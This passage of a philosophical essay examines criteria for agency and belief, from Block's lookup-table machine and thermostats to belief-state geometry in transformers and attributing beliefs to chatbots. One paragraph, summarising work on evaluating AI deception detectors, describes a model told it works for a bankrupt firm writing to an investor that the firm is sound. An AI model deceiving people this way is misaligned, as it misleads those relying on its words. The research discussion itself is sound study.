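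This concession weakens the criterion. The judge predicts the machine's behavior, so by the criterion the machine is the agent, but Dennett allows that the agent may be a team of programmers who died years ago. Wilde's case differs because he composed the replies himself, for his own use. A closer parallel is Block's chess player Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly in both games, but this is not evidence that he is good at chess.

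McDermott objects that the table needn't copy anyone. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a human mind. An automatic procedure could work out all the program's replies in advance and store them, as programmers often do to make software faster. McDermott concludes that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we would credit to the original program. His argument makes the comparison with a toaster less obvious, but its last step is open to doubt, because a program that calculates square roots can also print a table of them, and the table doesn't calculate anything. Block says that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, so his case depends on how simple the processing is, not on who wrote the replies.

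### A body under remote control

In *Sense and Content* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a body that looks and acts like a person's but moves in response to radio signals from a computer on Mars. The computer stores a vast table listing what a typical human would do after any history of stimulation. An observer on Earth who attributed beliefs and desires to the body could predict its behaviour as well as she predicts her neighbours'.

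The remote control raises a separate problem. If a Martian at a set of levers replaced the computer, there would then be an agent, but it would be the Martian and not the body. Block makes a similar point about a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies if a sensible person is at the other end, although the radio itself cannot produce them.

A defender of the predictive criterion has a good answer to this part of the case, which is to count the signals from Mars as inputs. The body's policy is then to move as instructed, and we can predict that without attributing beliefs or desires to the body. The pattern the observer found belongs to the body and its controller together. This answer doesn't work for Block's machine, because the table is inside the machine and its only input is the judge's typing.

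### Bennett: more than one mechanism

Peacocke also took part in a dispute about simpler creatures. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett argues that explaining behaviour by a goal is legitimate only if no single mechanism accounts for the same behaviour. In his example, we could say that a thermostat tries to keep a room close to 68 °F, or that its switch closes at 66 °F and opens at 70 °F. The second description covers everything the first does, so Bennett calls the first "false". He would say the same of a chameleon that catches flies with its tongue, if a simple causal link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement explained every catch.

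Peacocke replies that a creature might have only one way of catching flies and still want to catch them. Bennett answers that such a creature may respond to many different sights, sounds and smells, in which case it meets his condition. But if it always makes one kind of movement after one kind of stimulus, he sees no strong intuition that it has a goal.

The answer depends on what counts as a single mechanism, since a human brain is in some sense one mechanism too. For Bennett, a mechanistic account must group inputs by how they strike the senses and outputs by how the body moves. He gives the example of an escaping animal, which may run, hide or climb. Its behavior has no such account, because its inputs are alike in being evidence of danger.

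The table meets this standard. Suppose the judge spends ten minutes trying to find out Aunt Bertha's age, and the machine puts him off with jokes, complaints and changes of subject. Neither his questions nor the replies need to have any words in common. They belong together only because each question is an attempt to learn her age and each reply keeps it from him. One procedure, searching the table, produces all of these replies, but it also produces every remark about the weather, so it doesn't explain what the evasive replies have in common.

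Apart from intuition, Bennett's reason for his condition is that chemical explanations are more general and more precise than explanations in terms of wants, so we need some justification for using the latter. We have one if they reveal a pattern that chemical explanations would not. This is a reason for mentioning a goal in some cases and not others, but it doesn't show that the thermostat has no goal, because the less useful of two descriptions may still be true. Bennett relies on the reaction he expects us to have to the chameleon, "Oh, so that's all it was!", to support that further claim.

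### Dretske: controlled by meaning

Under Dretske's criterion, a belief explains what someone does only if its meaning helps explain why it has the effects it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him among the defenders of the causal theory of action, but he asks for more than a belief that causes a movement. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he gives the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the sound would have broken the glass even if they had meant something else.

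Dretske thought that, through learning, a brain state could come to control behavior partly because of what it indicates. Suppose a rat receives food whenever it presses a lever after a bell. Some state of its brain already occurs when the bell rings. Training connects this state to the movement of the rat's paw because the state indicates the bell. If the state had indicated something unrelated to food, the training would not have made the connection.

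The metal strip in a thermostat indicates the temperature and controls the heating. An engineer connected the strip to the heating because of what it indicates. But Dretske holds that this is a fact about the engineer's reasons, and that the thermostat has none of its own. The table fails in the same way. Each of its states records what the judge has typed so far, but only the programmers' understanding of those words explains why a particular reply follows.

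Of the four proposals, Dretske's is the most closely connected to an account of acting for a reason. But it has an awkward consequence for an atom-for-atom copy of the trained rat. The copy would press the lever at the bell, but by Dretske's criterion it wouldn't yet do so for a reason, because it has learned nothing. Dennett regards such duplicates as one more case that a theory of mind can ignore. Copies of computer programs are harder to ignore, because people make them every day. If a program learned a task and someone then made an exact copy of it, we would have to decide whether the copy inherits the original's history, and we couldn't settle that by examining how the copy works now.

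### Barandiaran: norms of one's own

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde complained that most definitions of agency are too loose to guide research. In their "minimal" account, an agent must define its own individuality, which means that the agent, not an observer, separates itself from its surroundings. It must also be the active source of what it does in those surroundings, a condition they call interactional asymmetry, and regulate this activity according to norms. Abel and colleagues restated the account as four conditions.

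A bacterium builds and repairs the membrane that encloses it. It swims towards food, and if it swims the wrong way for long enough, it will starve and the membrane will break down. The norm of swimming towards food is therefore the bacterium's own, since its existence depends on meeting it. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax it burns, but it does nothing to find more wax when the candle runs low. Barandiaran and colleagues think that even some precursors of cells would meet all three conditions.

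The thermostat does not meet this account's conditions for agency. A factory made its case, and nothing the thermostat does keeps the case together. The norm of 20 °C belongs to the people in the house, because they, not the thermostat, suffer if the room falls to 10 °C. The thermostat comes closest to being an active source when it switches the heating on, but it does so only after the room cools. The table also fails, because it types only after the judge has typed and would last just as long if it talked nonsense. Neither device has a metabolism, which the account also requires.

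This is a positive account of agency, and it also settles whether a goal belongs to the system or only to someone who uses or describes it, which the predictive criterion leaves open. The step from having norms of one's own to having a metabolism is doubtful. A hunger striker is clearly an agent, yet she acts on a norm that works against her survival. Her norm must come from somewhere other than her metabolism, so we need a reason why a machine's norm couldn't do so too. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces a path from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, and bases agency on autonomous systems that are far from equilibrium, as all living things are. That may be how agency arose on Earth, but a further argument is needed to show that nothing could become an agent in another way.

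### Kagan: rules that change

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan and colleagues propose a condition that every agent must meet, but they don't define agency. In their equations, I is the input, R is the response, ε is random error and t is time.

| Class | Equation | Description |
|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t) | The system only scales its input by a factor α, which doesn't depend on the input |
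| II | R(t) = 𝒯[I(t)] + ε(t) | The system transforms its input by a fixed rule 𝒯, and may have a memory |
| III | Rₜ = 𝒯ₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ and 𝒯ₜ₊₁ = 𝒢(𝒯ₜ, Rₜ) | The system's response also changes the rule, in a way given by 𝒢 |

Only systems in Class III can be agents, though not all of them are. Kagan and colleagues illustrate the classes with simulations. Their example for Class II is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. When they apply a regularly alternating voltage, a graph of current against voltage settles into a loop that repeats exactly. For Class III, they add a mechanism that slowly adjusts the memristor's sensitivity in response to its recent activity, which makes the loop drift.

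Kagan and colleagues put thermostats in two classes, listing "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineer's term for control that switches fully on or fully off. By the second kind they may mean a device like Bennett's, which switches on at 66 °F and off at 70 °F. At 68 °F such a device carries on with whatever it was doing, so it needs one bit of memory. But even the simplest thermostat doesn't fit the Class I equation. In Class I, anyone who knows how the system works can recover the input from the output, apart from the error, whereas nobody can work out from "heating on" whether the room is at 19 °C or 5 °C. Kagan and colleagues also say that a Class II rule may apply a threshold. Their simulated thermostat is actually a timer, because its switch follows a clock and ignores the input.

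These slips matter because the line between Classes II and III, where Kagan and colleagues locate the condition for agency, is not firm. We can treat the current rule of any Class III system, 𝒯ₜ, as part of its memory. The system then follows a fixed procedure of applying the rule in memory to the input and updating the memory by 𝒢. Because this procedure never changes, the system now belongs to Class II. Kagan and colleagues reason this way about the plain memristor. Its resistance changes with its history, but they count its rule as fixed because the equations that govern the change stay the same. The equations that govern the adaptive memristor stay the same too. Kagan and colleagues could reply that the adaptive memristor's sensitivity changes slowly and belongs to the rule, while its other state changes quickly and does not. This choice may be sensible, but the observer makes it, and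 they had objected to an account of agency that depends on the observer's frame of reference.

The class of Block's machine depends on what counts as its rule. If the rule is to search the table, it never changes, and the machine is in Class II. If the rule is the reply the machine would now give to each possible remark, then every reply it gives changes the rule, and the machine is in Class III.

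The same is true of a language model with fixed weights. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model continues a text. Suppose a user asks the model to invent a code word for "yes" and use it from then on. The model invents one, and this changes its later answers. If the model's rule is its weights, the rule hasn't changed, the conversation so far is a memory, and the model is in Class II. If its rule is how it would respond to the next message, its own output has changed the rule, and it is in Class III. Kagan and colleagues put recurrent neural networks, which feed their own earlier states back into themselves, in Class III. The weights of these networks are also fixed in ordinary use. If a recurrent network qualifies because its changing state affects how it responds, a language model should qualify because of its changing text. If a recurrent network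 qualifies only while training is altering its weights, then neither kind of system is in Class III after its training ends.

The main support for the condition is the intuition that a thermostat merely reacts and a true agent does more. Kagan and colleagues also argue that behaviour can mislead us about what is happening inside a system, but this is a reason to look inside, not to look for changing rules in particular. A chess program that plans twenty moves ahead but never learns from its games would fail the condition if we count its program as its rule. Anyone who thinks planning is enough for agency will take this as evidence against the condition.

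## Can attributed beliefs and goals be found inside a system?

Block, Dretske and Kagan think we must look inside a system to learn whether it thinks or acts. Suppose we open a small machine that records coin tosses and find two counters in it. After three heads and a tail, they read 3 and 1. An observer who says the machine now believes the coin favours heads needs some reason to call these numbers a belief, because the numbers are all she can see.

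### When a state can stand for a belief

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, give a condition that any such reading must meet. The observer chooses an interpretation map, which assigns a belief to each internal state, and a model of how the inputs arise. Write B_y(H) for the probability that her reading gives to a hypothesis H when the machine is in state y. If the machine receives the input s and moves to state y′, the belief she assigns to y′ must be the one that Bayes' rule produces from the old belief:

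B_y′(H) = B_y(H) × P(s | H) / P(s)

Here P(s) is the overall probability of the input, given the old belief. A more general version of the condition allows the world to change between inputs.

In the coin machine, the hypotheses are the possible values of p, the coin's chance of landing heads. A Beta(a, b) belief spreads its probability over these values in proportion to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and it gives heads a probability of a/(a + b) on the next toss. Suppose the observer reads h heads and t tails as the belief Beta(h + 1, t + 1), which is proportional to pʰ(1 − p)ᵗ. When another head comes, Bayes' rule multiplies this by p, giving pʰ⁺¹(1 − p)ᵗ. That is Beta(h + 2, t + 1), the belief her map assigns to the machine's new state, so the reading is consistent.

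Other readings are also consistent. The observer could take the machine's prior to be Beta(10, 10), a moderately firm belief that the coin is fair, and read the state as Beta(h + 10, t + 10). Or she could suppose that the machine considers only two possible coins, one that lands heads three-quarters of the time and one that lands heads a quarter of the time.

| Reading | Chance of heads after 3 heads and 1 tail | After another head |
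|---|---|---|
| Beta(h + 1, t + 1) | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Beta(h + 10, t + 10) | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Two possible coins | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The condition does exclude some readings, including one that sounds natural. Suppose the observer says that after three heads and a tail, the machine is certain that p is 3/4, the proportion of heads so far. After another head, she would have to say it is certain that p is 4/5. But Bayes' rule never changes a belief held with certainty, so this reading is inconsistent.

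None of this depends on what the machine is connected to. If the tosses strictly alternated between heads and tails, the machine could still be consistently interpreted as growing more confident that the coin was fair and never noticing the pattern. Virgo and colleagues deliberately allow such cases, because a reasoner can be consistent but wrong. They conclude that the machine's dynamics can't determine which interpretation is correct, although something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention, might.

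The condition is also sensitive to very unlikely state changes. For machines with finitely many states, Virgo and his co-authors show that consistency depends only on which states can follow which, not on how probable each change is. If any state could follow any other after any input, the only consistent readings would assign the same belief to every state. A real chip may well have a tiny chance of jumping from any state to any other, in which case the condition, taken literally, would rule out attributing to it any belief that ever changes. Virgo and his co-authors expect similar conditions for approximate reasoning, which would suit real devices better, but they don't supply one.

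### Same guesses, different memories

A simpler machine might store only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. The reading with two possible coins also works for this machine, because under that reading a head and a tail cancel out exactly. The Beta readings don't work, because under them seeing one head and one tail makes a nearly fair coin more likely. After a head and then a tail, this machine is back in the state it started from, so the observer must assign it the same belief as before.

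Each machine can be given a display that guesses the next toss. The display shows "heads" if there have been at least as many heads as tails, and "tails" otherwise. The two machines then have the same policy, but one of them can be interpreted in ways that the other can't. This differs from the approach of McGregor and colleagues, whose transducers and teleo-environments leave out internal states.

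This test can separate two systems with the same policy, which might appeal to a critic who wants agents to have the right mechanism. But the machine with the larger memory admits more interpretations, and Block's table of conversations has the largest memory of all, because its state is the whole conversation so far. We can choose any starting belief about the judge and any model of what people type, work out what Bayes' rule would give after each possible conversation, and assign that belief to the matching state, which makes the interpretation consistent by construction. The machine that Block compared with a toaster therefore has a consistent interpretation map for almost any beliefs we like, so whatever it lacks must be something else.

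### Adding a goal

Virgo and his colleagues call a machine that only updates its beliefs a reasoner. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo add goals and actions to get from a reasoner to an agent. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard description of a task in which someone can't see the full state of the world. It specifies the hidden states, how actions change them, what signals they produce, and a reward for each action in each state. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible on average, with later rewards counting for less.

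Their definition sets two conditions. First, the machine's states must have a consistent interpretation as beliefs about the hidden state, and this interpretation must now account for the effects of the machine's own actions. Second, the machine's output in every state must be the best action given the belief assigned to that state.

Suppose the coin machine earns a reward for every correct guess. It can't affect the coin, so its best guess is "heads" whenever its attributed belief makes heads more likely than tails. Under Beta(h + 1, t + 1), heads is more likely when h is greater than t, which fits the display. Beta(h + 10, t + 10) and the reading with two coins lead to the same guesses, so they fit too. But Beta(h + 1, t + 10), which starts with a strong belief that the coin favours tails, no longer fits. After three heads and a tail, a machine with that belief should guess tails, but the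 display shows heads. Adding a goal rules out one kind of reading and leaves the others. It also allows trivial readings, such as one on which the reward is the same whatever the machine does.

Biehl and Virgo contrast their approach with that of Dennett, who asks whether the intentional stance predicts a system better than its physics does. They assume that the observer already knows how the internal states change, which they admit is "a strong assumption", and ask whether she can consistently give those states a meaning. Comparing predictions would tell her little, since she has nothing left to predict, but checking consistency still gives her a definite answer. That answer doesn't depend on how well she can calculate, so the approach also avoids Nozick's problem of the Martians. However, she can no longer dismiss the lectern for Dennett's reason, that attributing beliefs to it predicts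 nothing new.

Biehl and Virgo apply the word "agent" to a system paired with an interpretation, not to the system alone. The hidden states and rewards in the interpretation need not exist outside the observer's mathematics. Even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as believing that it influences the world.

### Beliefs for every regulator

In 1970 Roger Conant and the cybernetician Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Their proof covered only regulators that are not needlessly complex, and researchers have since built many simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove something close to the 1970 title by changing what it means to have a model.

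In this version, a belief is a set of possibilities with no probabilities attached. The observer chooses a "good set", the combined states of the system and its surroundings that count as success. She then looks for a subset of the good set that the system and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. If there is one, the system is a good regulator. When the system is in state x, she says it believes its surroundings are in one of the states that occur together with x in this subset.

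A thermostat in a simplified room shows how this works. The room warms by one degree each minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat then senses whether the room is below 20 °C and sets the heating for the next minute. It succeeds if the room stays between 19 and 21 °C. If the room starts at 20 °C with the heating off, it cools to 19 and the heating comes on. A minute later the room is back at 20 and the heating goes off, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. On this reading, when the heating is on, the thermostat believes that the room is at 19 °C, and when the heating is off, it believes that the room is at 20 °C.

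The observer could also include "resting at 21", since a resting thermostat in a room at 21 °C moves to "resting at 20". Under this interpretation, the resting thermostat believes that the room is at 20 or 21. If it then senses "OK", a perfect reasoner would work out that the room has cooled to 20, because cooling from 20 would have produced "too cold". The thermostat's next state still stands for "20 or 21". The theorem allows this kind of forgetting, provided the system never excludes a possibility that its information leaves open.

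The theorem states that a system is a good regulator if and only if the observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs that always imply its goal is met. This holds whether the system regulates a room or its own body temperature, and in both cases the beliefs are about the system's surroundings.

But the theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its one belief never changes, however complicated it is. Virgo and colleagues call such a reading trivial and advise against taking it seriously. They contrast it with a detective, whose state changes with every clue and witness, so the beliefs attributed to her track what she learns. They don't yet have a measure of how trivial a reading is, and without one the theorem does little to help determine whether a system is an agent. It guarantees that beliefs can be attributed to anything that regulates successfully,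 so finding them is no evidence of anything beyond that success.

The observer also has to decide where the system ends, what it is trying to do and how it is supposed to do it. The paper considers ways to remove the observer from the theory, such as studying every possible combination of these choices at once or ranking them by a numerical measure.

### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues instead count a system as an agent if it would have adapted its policy had its actions affected the world differently. A policy here is the rule the system uses on each occasion, after it has had time to learn.

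Their test case is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.30. An experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and runs enough trials for the mouse to learn this. An agent that wants cheese will start heading left. She can also change the ice. If the mouse slipped three times in four, an agent would head away from the cheese in order to slide into it.

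She can also find out which outcome the mouse wants by handing out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese, changes in the ice will no longer affect what it does. If it still adjusts to the ice, it must care about its position for some other reason.

The thermostat fails this test. If an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they count the process of training a program by reward as an agent, but generally not the program itself once training is over and its policy is fixed. For Biehl and Virgo, by contrast, a thermostat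 that had a consistent interpretation before the rewiring still has it, but its beliefs about the heater are now wrong.

Although this definition is causal, the experimenter intervenes only on the ice and the cheese, not on anything inside the mouse. If we count everything that happens in the trials as input, the mouse's learning is part of its policy in McGregor's sense. The experiment is therefore a demanding test of behaviour, and Block's machine would do well on it. If the judge announced that he would reward rude replies from now on, the machine would respond as Aunt Bertha would.

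Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly under certain assumptions, including that every agent always acts optimally. When the assumptions fail, it can make mistakes, such as merging a person and a robot with exactly the same goal into one agent. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If she leaves out the cheese and records only the mouse's position, the procedure will identify position as the goal.

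MacDermott and colleagues add that the procedure can give opposite answers for essentially the same causal model, depending on whether the modeller includes separate variables for the rules that govern the cheese, the ice and the mouse. They also object that it has to assume some variables represent what agents value, and that it gives a yes-or-no answer to a question Dennett considered a matter of degree.

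### Belief states in a transformer

An advantage of studying neural networks is that experimenters can read and change every number inside them. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in many texts. At each position in a text, it holds a list of numbers, or activations, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds to it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for beliefs in these numbers.

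They generated the training data themselves, so they knew what an ideal observer would believe at every point. In one of their examples, a source produces a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point and sees "01" can be certain that the random digit comes next. If she sees "10" instead, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases she gives the next digit an even chance of being 0, but her beliefs about the source differ, so she makes different predictions about the digit after that. It is certain to be 0 after "01" and has a 75% chance of being 1 after "10".

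To predict later tokens well, a network must distinguish between cases that have the same next-token prediction but different later ones, even though it is trained only to predict the next token. Shai and his co-authors therefore expected to find the ideal observer's beliefs in the activations, including these distinctions.

Their first experiment used a source called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens. The ideal observer's belief is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle. Over all possible inputs, the points form a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer on this data, then used linear regression to look for a weighted sum of its 64 last-layer activations that matched each probability across all inputs. The regression's estimates reproduced the fractal with an average squared error of about 0.0004.

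Regression on 64 numbers can find patterns that aren't there, so they ran several checks:

- The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it wasn't built into the network from the start.
- When they fitted the regression to 20% of the data, it still worked on the other 80%.
- When they shuffled the beliefs so that each input had the wrong one, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle.

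A second experiment separated beliefs from predictions. The source produces two random bits and then a third that shows whether the first two differ. An ideal observer can be in 36 states of belief about the source, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. This time no single layer contained the beliefs, but all the layers together did. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of beliefs in the activations and compared it with the distance between the same two beliefs in the ideal observer. The ideal beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the activation distances (R² = 0.95), while the next-bit predictions accounted for 31%.

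The regression is in effect an interpretation map, since it turns an internal state into a set of probabilities. But it is much more restricted than the maps that Virgo's condition allows. We can compute the ideal belief from any complete record of the input, so with a complicated enough map we could find it in Block's table or in the text itself. A weighted sum can compute much less by itself, and this one also had to succeed on inputs that weren't used to fit it. Like Millhouse's test for real patterns, these restrictions favour systems that are easy to interpret.

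Failing the test proves less than passing it, because a network may keep all the information it needs in a form that this method misses. Shai and colleagues report that Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly, although no weighted sum of its activations reveals the beliefs. Their own networks were tiny, and the sources had only three to five hidden states. For ordinary language, the beliefs would have far more dimensions than a network has activations, so the network could store them only in compressed form.

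### Editing a belief

Finding a belief in the activations doesn't show that the network uses it. The belief may be like the lamp on a thermostat, which comes on with the heating but does nothing to produce the heat. In 2024 Shai and his colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether their networks updated the beliefs they had found.

Later work has looked for the process that updates beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes a procedure based on attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from earlier tokens. Bayes' rule updates beliefs one token at a time, but attention processes tokens in parallel, so the procedure is a constrained version of the rule.

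*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers edited a language model's activations to represent a different belief, then checked whether later layers and the final output changed to match. Because beliefs contain predictions, a change in output may come only from the part of the edit that concerns the next token. The researchers therefore also changed the belief without changing the next-token prediction, like the difference between having seen "01" and having seen "10". These edits still had a distinctive effect on the model's later representations, which is hard to explain if only the prediction mattered.

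The experiments in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) used sources made of several interacting parts. The experimenters replaced the network's belief about one part and compared its output with what Bayes' rule would give if only that belief had changed. They also tried intermediate edits, in steps of an eighth, which generally correspond to beliefs that no real input would produce. The ordinary method of finding beliefs sometimes failed because it picked out directions in the activations that tracked the belief but had little effect on the output. The experimenters had to fit the map between activations and beliefs in a different way before their edits worked.

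These experiments bear directly on the objection that attributed beliefs may do nothing to produce behaviour. When an edit works, something inside the system varies with the attributed belief and helps produce the output.

### From representation to belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling a language model's internal representation a belief. The representation should mostly be right about matters on which we would expect the model to have beliefs. It should also be coherent, so that if it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it doesn't give "Paris is not in France" 0.8. The same method of reading beliefs should work across subjects, such as geography and chemistry. Finally, the model must use the representation in producing its output.

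The belief states in small transformers do well on accuracy and coherence because they closely match probabilities that follow Bayes' rule. The editing experiments provide evidence that the networks use these states. Uniformity is harder to judge in a network trained only on the output of a three-state source. A thermostat's bent strip is usually accurate and certainly in use, but it represents only temperature, so it has no range of subjects across which to be uniform. These requirements come in degrees, as belief does for Dennett.

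In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers wants researchers to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence, which are directed at a proposition like "it is hot outside". He calls the central challenge "thought logging", building a tool that records all of a system's relevant attitudes as they change. Finding the concepts a system is using isn't enough for this. A group of activations that responds to heat might be active because the system believes the room is hot, because it wants the room to be hot, or because someone has just mentioned the weather. To record the right attitude, a researcher needs a theory of what gives an internal state its content and what makes it a belief rather than a desire. Philosophers have proposed several conflicting theories of this kind.

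If the experimenter changes the coin machine's counters from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3, the display changes from "heads" to "tails", which shows her that the counters matter. But Beta(h + 1, t + 1), Beta(h + 10, t + 10) and the reading with two coins all predict the same display for every setting of the counters, so no edit of this kind can show which of the three beliefs the machine has. She could tell them apart if the display showed a probability instead of a guess, since after three heads and a tail it would show 0.67, 0.54 or 0.70 respectively.

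Transformers do output probabilities, which is one reason the results about them are more informative than a consistent reading of the coin machine would be. But these results don't fully determine the content of the attributed beliefs. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of hidden states could generate the same data. They choose the smallest set, which amounts to treating a belief as a set of expectations about future tokens. This choice is reasonable, but the network would be the same whether its tokens came from a coin, a weather station or another program. Like Dennett's plain thermostat, it has beliefs about its source only because someone has connected it to that source.

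Looking inside a system therefore leaves a smaller version of the problem of interpretation. Where the edits work, they show that the attributed beliefs affect behavior. But the inner workings have not yet been shown to settle what those beliefs are about without an observer choosing a model. The transformer experiments also concern only beliefs. Shai and his colleagues found the beliefs of an ideal predictor represented in the network, but nothing that corresponds to the network's goals as the dial corresponds to a thermostat's goal.

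## What does the intentional stance tell us about AI systems?

When an observer attributes a belief to a chatbot, it is less obvious what has the belief than it is with a thermostat. The chatbot's replies come from a neural network, a set of numbers that many computers may be running at once. The replies present a character, usually a polite assistant with a name. Developers often add tools, such as a web browser, and a memory that lasts between conversations. An observer can apply the intentional stance to the network, the character or the whole system, and the results may differ.

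### Which system is being interpreted?

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot on Monday that her meeting has moved to Thursday, and the chatbot saves this in a file. On Tuesday she opens a new conversation and asks when the meeting is. Monday's conversation did not change the network, so without the file it could only guess. An observer can correctly predict the answer "Thursday" by attributing a belief about the meeting to the network and its file together, but should not attribute that belief to the network alone.

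The same network can produce different characters. *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (2023) describes how small changes to an assistant's opening instructions produced confident, insecure, kindly and arrogant versions of it. If a user asked whether her program would run, the confident version might say "certainly" and the insecure one "I think so". She would attribute a firmer belief to the confident version, although the same network produced both replies. In the builders' view, the model generates what the character would say rather than speaking for itself.

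Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask where a chatbot's mind would be, if it had one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews the options. David Chalmers rejects the model, partly because a model is an abstract object that might never run anywhere. He considers the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. But some services switch models in the middle of a conversation, for instance from a standard model to one that reasons at length, and on this view the conversation would involve two minds. Chalmers therefore proposes the "thread", a series of instances that take over the conversation one after another. Jonathan Birch calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion, because he thinks too little connects one step of the network's calculation with the next for anything to persist. *Where is the Mind?* favors the virtual instance.

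Someone who only wants to predict a chatbot can choose whichever of these systems suits her purpose, but she has to keep to that choice, because evidence about one may not apply to another. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) shows how to check whether it does. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a problem for a while, then started several continuations from the same point and compared the beliefs they inferred for each. The inferred beliefs changed meaningfully as the model reasoned, so it can be useful to attribute a belief to one instance and not to the model in general.

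### The dispute over language models

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. One of his examples is the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. A language model can give sensible answers without having settled on an object. When the user gives up, it names something that fits all its answers so far, and if she regenerates that reply, it may name something else. She could predict each answer by supposing that the chatbot had an object in mind, but she would then expect it to name the same object both times. A model that first writes down an object where the user can't see it would do so, so the result depends on how the system is set up.

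Shanahan thinks we can use words like "believes" for the character, provided we remember that it is a character. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein (2024) went further. They argued that language models have genuine internal representations of the world, by the standards of several philosophical theories of representation. They thought the case for agency was weaker than the case for belief, because a system with intentions needs stable dispositions to act in ways that serve its desires, and they found the evidence for these inconclusive.

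*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, defends the intentional stance on Dennett's own grounds, as the best tool available. Nobody wrote the rules that a language model follows, so there is no program to consult as there was with the 1971 chess computer, and knowing the hardware doesn't help a user write a better prompt. A reader objected that there isn't just one intentional stance. We say that both a thermostat and a person "want" a warm room, but we expect only the person to plan ahead. Calling a chatbot helpful likewise tells us little until we know what its helpfulness involves. A chatbot without a memory, for example, won't remember tomorrow what you asked it today, as a helpful friend would.

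*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that the stance is often useful for language models, but gives two reasons why it is harder to apply to them than to people or animals. What a model appears to believe changes easily with context, and models readily treat a described situation as a role to play. Suppose a researcher tells a model that it works for a bankrupt firm and asks it to write to an investor. If the model writes that the firm is financially sound, it may be deceiving the investor, or it may be playing a part in what it takes to be a story.

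*AI and World Models* (2026) denies that language models contain any beliefs, and attributes the impression that they do to a human instinct to see a mind in anything that can converse. People do have this instinct, so a user's impression is poor evidence. But Dennett's criterion depends on whether predictions succeed, and the belief states that researchers have found in small transformers are evidence against such a flat denial. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful, arguing that describing a system in intentional terms is not evidence that it has intentional states, and that separate support is needed to show that it does. This is close to Dennett's position in 1971, but by 1981 he thought that no further support was needed if the descriptions predicted well enough.

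### Can one number predict sixteen answers?

Smolin and Wilder tested whether such descriptions predict well. They gave language models three kinds of problem, each with one unknown fact: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. They used 500 cases of each kind and asked the model 16 different questions about each case.

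The researchers asked the model for a probability in some questions and a decision in others, such as whether to test the patient. They posed many of the decisions in three ways, all of which would lead a rational agent to the same choice. They might tell the model to act if the probability of disease was above one third, tell it that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet on the disease at odds of 2 to 1.

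If the model has a belief about the patient, a single number z, its degree of belief, should predict all 16 answers. For a decision with threshold τ, Smolin and Wilder assume

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of τ)

where α is a general leaning towards acting and β measures how sharply the model's behaviour changes at the threshold. Take α = 0, β = 4 and a threshold of one third, which is odds of 1 to 2. If z is one half, its odds are twice those of the threshold, so the odds of acting are 2⁴, or 16 to 1, and the model orders the test about 94% of the time. If z is one fifth, it does so only about 6% of the time.

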